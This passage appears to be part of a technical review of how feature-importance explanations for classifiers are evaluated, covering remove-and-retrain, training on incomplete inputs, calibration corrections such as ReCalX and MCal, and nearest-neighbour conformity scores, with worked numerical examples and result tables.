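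Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and removed the other twelve first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the four informative features, which they took as the correct result. However, all 16 features also shared a source of noise. A linear model can use the twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four, so the original model probably did depend on them. Retraining hides this dependence, though it correctly shows that the twelve carry no information about the label by themselves.

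Remove and retrain scores can also depend on the shape of the region an explanation selects. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of removal that use no information about any network. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels were removed, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Lower accuracy counts as a better score, so the rectangle did much better. It can hide the bird's whole head, while scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels.

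They then blurred the importance maps from several methods before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's faults. This may partly explain Hooker and colleagues' ranking, since they noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

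Retraining has some use as a check on the original network. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on photographs with half of the patches removed. After that, ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less often when they removed patches, and its LIME explanations now did better than random ones. The Vision Transformer behaved much as it had before, so they argue that researchers can study the original Vision Transformer without retraining it.

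### Training the model on incomplete sentences

Hase and colleagues looked for a solution in which the model being tested is the same one being explained. They first compared five ways of hiding words in SNLI and the film-review dataset SST-2, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained with ten random seeds each. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every method hid randomly chosen tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how the tokens were replaced.

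Attention masking and the mask token did best. With BERT on film reviews, vectors of zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking. Averaging over plausible words, which Kim and colleagues had proposed, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The comparison put averaging at a disadvantage, however. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues hid ten different random sets of tokens in each sentence and took the majority prediction, so the result drew on ten partial versions of the sentence. Averaging was too slow for this, so they used only one partial version. BERT also had to fill many gaps at once, which is harder than replacing a single word.

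Their main proposal, Counterfactual Training, is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the beginning. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Because cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities, the model should learn how well a random fragment predicts the label, rather than become confident on every fragment.

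Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but accuracy on incomplete inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. Unlike with remove and retrain, the model explained is the same as the model tested, provided that developers deploy the new model. This method does not help explain a model that is already in use.

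The training also changed the scores that explanations received. Hase and colleagues gave each method up to 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Random search tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. Parallel Local Search, their own method, improved ten random sets step by step. The table gives results in percentage points for SNLI and for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

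| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, new training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SNLI, Parallel Local Search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
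| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| BoolQ, Parallel Local Search | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

With random search, comprehensiveness was lower after the new training on every dataset, by 24 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues attribute the high scores of ordinary models to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find sets of words that push confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the fall may also occur because training on fragments makes a model rely less on any particular word.

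Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points, while LIME won seven of ten on comprehensiveness. Only Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search. Random search tries sets of words until one scores well on the test, whereas LIME estimates each word's general effect without using the test scores, so these results don't show that random search explains the model better.

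### How an explanation can pass the test for the wrong reason

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on how the model responds to fragments, which may be largely unrelated to how it handles complete sentences. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a second model to recognise whether an input was a complete text, the words an explanation had picked out, or the words left over. Their program passed complete texts to the original classifier. It returned a confidence in the predicted class of 1 for the picked words and 0 for the leftovers.

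The predictions and explanations for complete texts stayed the same, but the scores rose. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of explanations based on the model's attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even explanations that highlighted random words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without the trick.

This experiment shows that two systems can agree on every real review and every explanation and still get very different scores. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because no ordinary classifier contains such a program. Hase and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem that can occur in ordinary models, because a search can find fragments that these models respond to in extreme ways.

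Hsia and colleagues also doubt that training on incomplete inputs is enough to make the tests reliable. Another test, EVAL-X, scores explanations using a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues got the best possible scores on it with explanations that only encoded the predicted label. Such an explanation might highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

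With images, the explanation method that scores best can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. The usual tests are deletion, which replaces the most important pixels first and tracks how fast the output falls, and insertion, which adds them first to a blank image. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on more than 15 explanation methods with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, fixed colours and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement.

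Even in a model that only adds up weighted inputs, which input matters most can depend on how the inputs are changed. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1 and the input values are 1 and 5. Setting an input to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 2 for the first input and 5 for the second. Adding 0.5 of noise instead changes the output by 1 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the first now matters more. Methods that multiply gradients by input values are ideal for measuring the effect of setting inputs to zero, and plain gradients are ideal for measuring the effect of adding noise.

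The insertion ranking was more stable, but Picard and colleagues consider this misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out-of-distribution, so a method scored well mostly by making the blank image look normal soonest. They also fed the network images made only of the replacement. With most replacements, it still predicted some class confidently, when it should have assigned every class about the same probability. None of the existing replacements removed information well without producing unfamiliar images. The researchers designed a new replacement for each network, an image that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer at zero, which improved the trade-off.

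Researchers still use these tests on language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports sufficiency and comprehensiveness for six models but notes that deleting tokens can shift the distribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another source of unfairness. A test that hides tokens in proportion to their scores removes more information for some methods than for others, because some spread importance over many tokens and others concentrate it in a few. The paper adjusts for how much information each method is expected to lose.

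Several recent papers try to soften or vary the removal of words. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses versions of the two tests that never delete a whole word. They randomly set some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero, so a word with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80% of them in the comprehensiveness test. But vectors with most of their numbers set to zero didn't appear in the model's training either. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises explanations directly for insertion and deletion scores. It evaluates them with two kinds of replacement and checks how much other choices change the results.

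*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of a faithful explanation. The explanation's scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind. A leave-one-out score for an ordinary classifier does not meet this definition, even if it predicts the drop in confidence exactly.

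## Does recalibrating the model repair its importance scores?

Recalibration only partly repairs importance scores. When there are only two classes, dividing every logit by the same temperature cannot change how leave-one-out ranks the words of a sentence, and an early test on film reviews showed no improvement. Corrections fitted to incomplete inputs do more, because they make the model's confidence on such inputs much more accurate and can change which features rank highest. However, results on some of the tests used to support these corrections would improve even if the explanations did not. The corrected scores also describe a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

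### An early test that failed

Feng and colleagues attributed strange importance scores partly to overconfidence, which temperature scaling can reduce. Wallace and colleagues tried it on leave-one-out scores for film reviews and found that the heatmaps looked much the same as before. They reasoned that a single temperature lowers confidence on complete and shortened sentences alike, so the influential words remain just as hard to pick out. They judged the heatmaps by eye and gave no numbers, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

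For two classes, however, a short argument shows that the ranking could not have changed. Let m be the margin for the complete review (the logit of the predicted class minus the other logit), and let m_i be the margin after deleting word i. With temperature T, the leave-one-out score is

g_i = s(m/T) − s(m_i/T), where s(m) = 1 / [1 + exp(−m)]

The term s(m/T) is the same for every word. The other term rises with m_i at any temperature, so the word whose deletion leaves the smallest margin always has the highest score. The scores' signs don't change either, because g_i is positive exactly when m_i is below m. The ranking also stays the same under any correction that replaces each probability with an increasing function of it, as long as the function is the same for every shortened sentence.

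Applied to the invented review "Thin plot but superb acting", a temperature of 2 gives these scores:

| Word deleted | Importance, T = 1 | Importance, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| but | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| acting | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| plot | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Thin | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The scores rank the words in the same order in both columns, but their relative sizes differ. A heatmap that shades words by the absolute value of their scores would make "but" darker than "Thin" at T = 1 and lighter than "Thin" at T = 2. Wallace and colleagues divided each score by the total for its sentence before drawing their heatmap, which would have hidden any overall shrinkage and left only small changes like this one.

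Temperature matters more when someone compares scores from different reviews. In the earlier saturation example, a word that added 3 to the margin scored 0.006 in a very positive review and 0.61 in a mixed one. With T = 2, the scores are 0.058 and 0.35, so the ratio between them falls from about 100 to about 6.

### Why three classes are different

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat", and a researcher covers two patches of it, one at a time. The logits here are invented:

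| Patch covered | Logits for cat, dog, fox | Probability of "cat", T = 1 | Probability of "cat", T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, 1, −5 | 0.731 | 0.551 |
| Right | 2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.752 | 0.477 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 3 changes which patch is scored as more important. At T = 1, covering the left patch leaves a lower probability than covering the right patch, but at T = 3, covering the right patch leaves the lower probability.

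The odds against "cat" are the sum of exp(−gap/T) over the other classes, where the gap is how far each class's logit is below the cat logit. At a low temperature, the sum depends mostly on the smallest gap, which is 1 (for the dog) with the left patch covered and 1.8 (for both rivals) with the right patch covered. Raising the temperature gives relatively more weight to larger gaps, so the two rivals at 1.8 eventually add up to more than the dog at 1 and the fox, which is 7 behind with the left patch covered and still adds little. The ranking of the patches switches at a temperature of about 1.16, a modest correction.

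The negative result on film reviews therefore may not apply to tasks with many classes. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, studied image classifiers with 100 to 200 classes and found that ordinary calibration often improved their heatmaps. They used temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that recombines the logarithms of all the class probabilities. On one network trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 20% to 4%.

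Recalibration helped most with two methods that use only the model's output, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small mask that lowers confidence as much as possible. To test the heatmaps, Scafarto and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how fast confidence fell. After recalibration, this lowered confidence faster than removing pixels at random on a larger share of images, in all but one combination of model and method. Heatmaps from Meaningful Perturbation also became smoother, with fewer scattered spots.

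In early trials, recalibration changed the heatmaps from three gradient methods, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, so little that Scafarto and colleagues left these methods out of the published comparison. Researchers often compute these heatmaps from logits, in which case dividing the logits by the temperature T only rescales the heatmap, and the study's normalisation would have removed that rescaling.

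One weakness of the deletion test is that each heatmap was scored on its own version of the model. If removing some pixels reduces a two-class logit margin from 8 to 2, confidence falls to 88% of its starting value. With T = 2, the same removal reduces it to 74%, so the calibrated model would score better even with an identical heatmap. Scafarto and colleagues checked for this bias by removing pixels at random from both versions, and found similar curves. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two versions could still respond differently when the most important pixels are removed first.

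### How calibration error enters an importance score

The temperature in these experiments came from complete inputs, but removal-based explanations depend mostly on incomplete ones. Decker and colleagues worked out how miscalibration on incomplete inputs affects measured importance. Their formula for the value of a feature set S, given earlier, takes only a few lines to derive.

Let q be the model's output when it sees only S, and let r be how often each label really occurs among the inputs that get this output. The average cross-entropy loss for those inputs is

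−Σ_k r_k ln q_k = H(r) + D(r‖q)

where H is entropy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if the probabilities were right, and the divergence is the extra loss from their being wrong. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

loss with S = H(Y | q) + calibration error of q

loss with no features = H(Y) + D(P_Y‖b)

where Y is the label, P_Y is the overall frequency of each label, and b is the model's output when every feature has been replaced. The value of S is the loss with no features minus the loss with S. Since H(Y) − H(Y | q) is by definition the mutual information I(q; Y), subtracting gives

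value of S = D(P_Y‖b) + I(q; Y) − calibration error of q

Overconfidence can give useful words a negative value. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and the model gives 0.5 when every word is masked, so there is no baseline bias. When it sees only the words in S, it always gives its chosen class 0.95 but is right only 75% of the time for either class. The information is worth 0.13 and the calibration error is 0.23, so the value of S is −0.09. Dividing the logits by 2.68 would lower the model's confidence to 0.75 and raise the value to 0.13 without changing any predictions.

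This form of the equation needs b to be constant. Painting every pixel black gives the same input each time, so the condition holds, but a completely blurred photograph still differs from other blurred photographs. The output then carries some information and some calibration error of its own, and the value of S becomes

value of S = [I(q; Y) − I(b; Y)] − [calibration error of q − calibration error of b]

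With blurring, even a perfectly calibrated model's importance score for S would measure only the information S adds to what the blurred image already shows. Decker and colleagues used both black pixels and blurring in their experiments.

### A bound that does not bite

The decomposition concerns averages over a dataset, and most people want to explain one prediction. Decker and colleagues therefore also give a bound for single explanations. Let φ be the scores of d features and φ* the scores the model would have given if it were perfectly calibrated under every removal. With probability at least 1 − δ,

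(1/d) Σ_i (φ_i − φ*_i)² ≤ 2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 4.9. A leave-one-out score or a Shapley value for a probability lies between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them is at most 4. At 95% confidence, the bound therefore rules out no possible error, however well calibrated the model is. Even with zero calibration error, it rules out some errors only at confidence levels below about 86%.

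The theorem gives an upper limit, so it couldn't show that miscalibration causes errors in any case. It also doesn't show that calibration is irrelevant to single explanations. The argument for recalibrating the model to improve single explanations has to come from experiments.

### One temperature for each amount of removal

The method that Decker and colleagues propose, ReCalX, replaces the single temperature with several. It works as follows:

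1. Divide the possible fractions of removed features into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. For each range, take 200 validation examples and remove random features from each one ten times, which gives 2,000 altered inputs.
3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on those inputs, using their true labels.
4. When computing an explanation, check what fraction of the features is missing and use the matching temperature.

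Within each range, temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class. It also keeps all the information the output carries about the label, because anyone who knows the temperature can reverse the scaling.

The table gives results on ImageNet when black pixels replaced the removed parts. Each figure is the largest calibration error at any removal level. The error is measured by the same divergence as in the derivation, so it isn't comparable with ECE.

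| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made the Vision Transformer worse, as it did with blurred pixels, possibly because the network was underconfident on complete photographs. The fitted temperature was therefore below one, which also raised the network's confidence on damaged photographs. On tabular data, ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest error in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. ReCalX lowered that error in all eight, by 7% to 92%.

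Errors usually grew as more features were missing, but ResNet-50's were largest when only a little of the image was missing. No single rule for the direction of the correction would therefore fit every model. Decker and colleagues found that a few hundred validation examples gave most of the benefit and that using more than ten ranges added little.

These figures are averages over random removals of a given size. A temperature fitted to photographs with half their patches missing may be right on average, yet too low when the missing half contains the animal and too high when it contains the sky. An explanation depends on the difference between those two cases. The theoretical results concern the error for every possible set of features, which nobody can measure for a photograph with many patches, since even 50 patches have about 10^15 subsets.

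### What the better confidence did for the explanations

Decker and colleagues tested the importance scores with remove and retrain, ranking the features of each tabular dataset by their average Shapley values over 1,000 examples. On an electricity price dataset, dropping the top three features raised the loss by 33% when the ranking came from the recalibrated model and by 24% when it came from the original. Wherever the two rankings differed, dropping features by the recalibrated model's ranking led to the larger loss. Results were similar on six other datasets, and also with LIME.

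This is good evidence that recalibration helps find features that carry information about the label. It is weaker evidence of what the original model relies on, because a new model can learn the same information from other features when it is retrained, as Hooker and colleagues showed with simulated data. ReCalX also fits its temperatures to the true labels, which moves the scores towards the label information that a retraining test measures.

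An earlier paper by the same team, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared explanations of 200 ImageNet photographs with the regions that people had marked as important. The figures are rank correlations:

| Model | Shapley, original | Shapley, ReCalX | LIME, original | LIME, ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.210 |
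| Vision Transformer | 0.126 | 0.172 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| SigLIP | 0.196 | 0.221 | 0.204 | 0.211 |

The share of positive importance that fell inside the box around the labelled object also rose, but by at most 2.4 percentage points. The correlations are still low after recalibration, and a network may have good reasons to use pixels that people ignore. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so for it to improve, recalibration must have changed which parts of the images ranked highest, not just the scale of the scores.

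### Are the scores more stable or only smaller?

Scale is a more serious problem for the claim that ReCalX makes explanations more stable. Decker and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet photographs very slightly and measured how much the importance scores changed, which they call sensitivity. Lower sensitivity is better. For LIME on the Vision Transformer with black pixels, average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16 and maximum sensitivity from 2.34 to 1.57. Both measures fell for every model and method, though in one case the maximum fell only from 0.777 to 0.776.

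For this kind of test they cite Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), who in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* defined the maximum sensitivity as

max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all inputs y within a distance r of x

where Φ(x) is the list of importance scores for x. A recent taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), gives the same definition. It does not divide by the size of the scores, so halving every score halves the sensitivity although the heatmap looks the same. A method that gave every input the same scores would have a sensitivity of zero, and Yeh and colleagues point out that such an explanation is worthless. They therefore paired sensitivity with a test of how well the scores predict changes in the output.

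If Decker and colleagues used the measure in this form, some of the improvement may come from the scores getting smaller. Raising the temperature of an overconfident model often shrinks the differences between its probabilities. But ReCalX can also leave the model's confidence on the complete input unchanged and lower it on incomplete inputs, which makes the scores larger.

The reported figures suggest that sensitivity was divided by the size of the scores. If two lists of scores are equally large but have nothing in common, the difference between them is √2, or about 1.41, times the size of either list. Before recalibration, the average sensitivity of KernelSHAP with black pixels was between 1.40 and 1.47 for all four image models, which would be an odd coincidence if sensitivity were measured in probability units. If the scores were divided this way, recalibration did make KernelSHAP more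 stable, but before it, a barely visible change to a photograph produced an almost unrelated explanation. After recalibration, the averages were still between 1.13 and 1.36.

### What ReCalX can and cannot reorder

The two-class argument also applies to ReCalX when the explanation method is leave-one-out. Every shortened sentence lacks one word, so they all get the same temperature and recalibration doesn't change their order. But the complete sentence may get a different temperature, which can change the signs of the scores. If ReCalX leaves "Thin plot but superb acting" at T = 1 and uses T = 2 for the versions with a word missing, the scores become 0.45 for "superb", 0.22 for "but", 0.17 for "acting", 0.14 for "plot" and 0.07 for "Thin". The ranking is unchanged, but "Thin" now appears to support the positive verdict.

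The corrected score for "Thin" combines two effects, the removal of a criticism and a general loss of certainty because a word is missing. This problem should be rare in long texts, because removing one word out of 20 leaves the sentence in the same range as the complete one, so both get the same temperature.

Shapley values are different because they combine removals of different sizes. Suppose a review contains only the words "nice", "cannot" and "fault", with these invented margins in favour of "positive":

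| Words present | Margin |
|---|---|
| None, "cannot" alone or "fault" alone | 0 |
| "nice" alone, "nice" with "cannot", or "nice" with "fault" | 1 |
| "cannot" with "fault" | 2 |
| All three | 3 |

Without recalibration, the Shapley value of "nice" is 0.18 and that of "cannot" is 0.14. Suppose the model is overconfident when only one word is left, so ReCalX uses T = 3 in that case and T = 1 when at least two words are present. The probability of "positive" for "nice" alone drops from 0.73 to 0.58. The Shapley value of "nice" then falls to 0.13 and that of "cannot" rises to 0.16, so "cannot" now ranks above "nice". Leave-one-out doesn't use the prediction for "nice" alone, so its ranking stays the same.

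Even with only two classes, a single temperature can reorder Shapley values, because rescaling changes some of the averaged differences more than others. It can also reorder LIME and RISE scores, which combine many removals too. The experiments are consistent with this. The negative result came from leave-one-out on two classes, and the improvements came from methods that combine removals or from tasks with many classes.

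### A correction that can change the prediction

Temperature scaling can't correct a model that leans towards the wrong class when parts of the input are missing. In the brain scans described earlier, blacking out irrelevant patches pushed predictions from "tumor" to "healthy". A higher temperature would only have made the network less sure of "healthy". MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, can change the class because it transforms the logits z into

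Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights, with one row and one column per class, and b adds a separate number to each class. To find W and b, a researcher runs the model on pairs of inputs, one complete and one with random features removed, and minimises the average of

−ln(corrected probability, on the incomplete input, of the class predicted for the complete input)

Sridhar and colleagues fit their correction without using the true labels. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of removed features, much as ReCalX fits a separate temperature for each fraction. For four classes, each correction has only 20 parameters, and fitting one took at most five seconds.

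A small invented example shows the intended effect. Suppose that blacking out any part of a scan tends to lower the tumour logit by 2 and raise the healthy logit by 2, and that MCal learns to undo this:

| Blacked out | Logits for tumor, healthy | Probability of "tumor" | Corrected logits | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 0 | 0.95 | 3, 0 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant patches | 1, 2 | 0.27 | 3, 0 | 0.95 |
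| The tumour | −1, 3 | 0.02 | 1, 1 | 0.50 |

Correction lowers the importance of the irrelevant patches from 0.68 to zero and that of the tumour from 0.93 to 0.45. The heatmap looks very different, but the tumour still ranks above the irrelevant patches. With two classes, MCal can change the order of leave-one-out scores only if it uses more than the margin (the difference between the two logits), for example by treating logits of 10 and 9 differently from logits of 1 and 0.

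### How MCal performed

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a Vision Transformer for images, Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions and XGBoost for tables. They hid features with black patches, a placeholder word or average values. Their main measure was missingness bias, for which lower is better. Two of the datasets show how the methods compared:

| Method | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer (table) |
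|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Different removal method | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Retraining on incomplete inputs | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Built-in support for missing features | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| Vector scaling | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| MCal | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

MCal also had less bias than retraining on most of the other datasets, which is surprising because it only adds a few numbers to the end of the model. Retraining did much better on brain scans, with a bias of only 0.0007. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that MCal usually did better because it had a separate correction for every removal level, while one retrained model had to handle them all. When they used a single correction for all levels, MCal typically did worse than retraining. Retraining also sometimes did better in longer training runs on the tabular data.

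The comparison with temperature scaling shows very little, because missingness bias counts only predicted classes. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it could not have improved the score. The small difference for chest X-rays, 0.165 against 0.170, must have some other source, such as a different random choice of patches. ReCalX would do no better on this measure, even though it nearly eliminated another Vision Transformer's calibration error. ReCalX corrects the model's confidence, while the missingness bias paper's method corrects which class the model predicts, so neither paper's main measure can rank the two.

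The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. MCal improved sufficiency for LIME and SHAP on the brain scans, but it is trained to restore the original prediction from incomplete inputs, so it should preserve more confidence for almost any choice of patches, including a random choice. Sridhar and colleagues also report that confidence dropped less when the highest-scoring patches were removed, which they count as greater robustness. DeYoung and colleagues call this drop comprehensiveness, and by their standard a smaller drop means a worse explanation.

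One example used GPT-4o mini on a medical exam question about the side effects of a cancer drug. After correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug's toxicity, and less to the anatomical word "suprapubic". Sridhar and colleagues note that medical experts would have to confirm that this is an improvement.

MCal may not suit tasks with many classes. Its number of weights grows with the square of the number of classes, so 1,000 classes would need just over a million. It is the same kind of correction as matrix scaling, which overfitted on CIFAR-100. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large weights or keeping only one weight per class. MCal also needs the model's logits, which some commercial services do not provide.

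### Which model do the corrected scores explain?

Corrected importance scores describe the original network plus the correction. ReCalX doesn't change the predicted class for any input, even when features are missing, but the probabilities now estimate how often each label is correct given the remaining features. A score based on them measures the evidence about the label that the network extracts, rather than how far the network's own output moves when features are removed.

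MCal also changes what the scores mean. It is trained to predict the model's own prediction on the full input, so the corrected output estimates how likely the model was to choose each class when nothing was hidden. A patch gets a high score if hiding it makes the original prediction hard to guess from the resulting logits. That is a reasonable definition of importance, but it doesn't require the original prediction to be right. If a network classifies every scan with a certain hospital's logo as "healthy", MCal uses "healthy" as the correct answer for those scans.

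When nothing is missing from the input, the model's prediction is the class with the largest logit, so MCal can always lower its loss by making the logits larger. A correction fitted to complete inputs would therefore push confidence towards 1, even on a scan that the original network had classified with a confidence of 0.6. The importance scores for that scan would then be computed from a starting confidence higher than the network's own.

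Developers can avoid the mismatch by deploying the corrected model, as Hase and colleagues proposed for models trained on incomplete inputs. The explanation then describes the system people use. This is easy with ReCalX, which leaves every decision unchanged. With MCal, developers would have to check that decisions on complete inputs stay the same. In tests by Sridhar and colleagues, MCal did not reduce accuracy on complete inputs.

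If the original model stays in use, the choice between corrected and uncorrected scores depends on whether the model also receives incomplete inputs in practice, as with the failed sensor described earlier. Patients' scans don't have black squares in them, so the corrected scores are better for a doctor who wants to know where the network saw signs of disease. But if the scanner sometimes fails to record part of an image, only the uncorrected scores would give any warning of a missed tumour.

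## Does another measure of uncertainty give better importance scores?

Other measures of uncertainty can give importance scores that look more sensible to people, but researchers have not shown that those scores describe the model more accurately. The main direct test, from 2018, replaced confidence with the share of similar training examples that support the prediction. Its heatmaps highlighted fewer irrelevant words, though part of the difference may come from how coarse the new measure is. Ensembles and dropout sampling are better-known measures of uncertainty, but few studies have used them to score features this way. Most recent researchers have instead looked for the features that make a model uncertain.

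### Counting similar training examples

Softmax confidence depends only on the logits from a network's last layer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared every layer with the training data instead. Their method works on a network that is already trained:

1. Run every training example through the network and store what each layer outputs, along with the example's label.
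2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the k stored examples with the most similar outputs.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Calculate the same count for several hundred examples kept out of training, using their correct labels.
5. Give each possible label a p-value, which is the share of held-out examples whose nonconformity is at least as high. Predict the label with the highest p-value.

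If 15 neighbours disagree with the label "positive", and 300 of 750 held-out examples have a count of 15 or more, the p-value of "positive" is 0.40. Papernot and McDaniel call the winning label's p-value its credibility. On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, their method changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. On distorted images and images from classes missing from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. The two measures are on different scales because credibility is a rank among held-out examples, not an estimate of the chance of being right.

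The count also ignores distance, since every input has k nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Suppose a network trained to classify cats, dogs and foxes receives a chest X-ray. If the nearest training photographs at every layer all show foxes, "fox" gets full support. The method depends on the neighbours of such inputs rarely agreeing at every layer.

Importance scores can use a simpler number called conformity, the share of all neighbours whose label matches the prediction. Suppose a network has four layers and the method finds 75 neighbours at each, or 300 in total. For a complete film review that the network labels positive, 285 neighbours are positive, so conformity is 0.95. Deleting the word "superb" lowers the count to 180 and conformity to 0.60, so the importance of "superb" is the difference, 0.35.

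### Conformity in place of confidence

Wallace and colleagues used this score, which they call conformity leave-one-out, with 75 neighbours per layer. They labelled the stored examples with the network's own predictions, so the neighbours' labels show how the network classifies similar inputs, even when it is wrong.

They first checked that nearest neighbours classify text as well as softmax does. They trained a convolutional network and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word, on five tasks: classifying film reviews, product reviews, questions by topic, opinions by polarity, and sentences as subjective or objective. Replacing softmax with nearest neighbours changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On a sixth task, SNLI, the LSTM's accuracy was 81.2% with softmax and 81.0% with nearest neighbours.

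They then compared heatmaps of film reviews. They divided each word's score by the total for its sentence and counted the word as highlighted if the result was at least 0.05. The reviews averaged about 20 words.

| Measure | Conformity | Confidence | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted per review | 3.65 | 5.79 | 5.32 |
| Average rank of "terribly" (1 = most negative word) | 7.9 | 1.68 | 1.1 |

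The second row comes from a test of whether the scores account for context. Wallace and colleagues had noticed that the confidence and gradient scores marked "terribly" as negative in a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". To see whether this happened more generally, they took positive reviews containing "great", replaced that word with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. In the 66 resulting examples, "terribly" was usually the most negative word by confidence or gradient, but not by conformity.

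On SNLI they looked at words that earlier researchers had identified as artefacts, meaning words that give away the label because of how people wrote the dataset. "Sleeping", for example, often appears in contradictions. The table shows the average importance rank of some of these words, where 1 is the most important word in the sentence:

| Word | Label it suggests | Rank by conformity | Rank by confidence |
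|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | Entailment | 2.93 | 3.26 |
| animal | Entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| tall | Neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| competition | Neutral | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sleeping | Contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| no | Contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 artefacts higher than confidence did, and "nobody" came first by both measures.

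### Do these scores describe the model better?

The "terribly" test compares a heatmap with a human reader's judgement. But if deleting "terribly" raises the softmax probability of "positive", the negative score correctly describes the softmax classifier. The network may treat "terribly" as a negative word wherever it appears. In that case, a heatmap that leaves the word unmarked looks better to the reader but hides a fault in the network.

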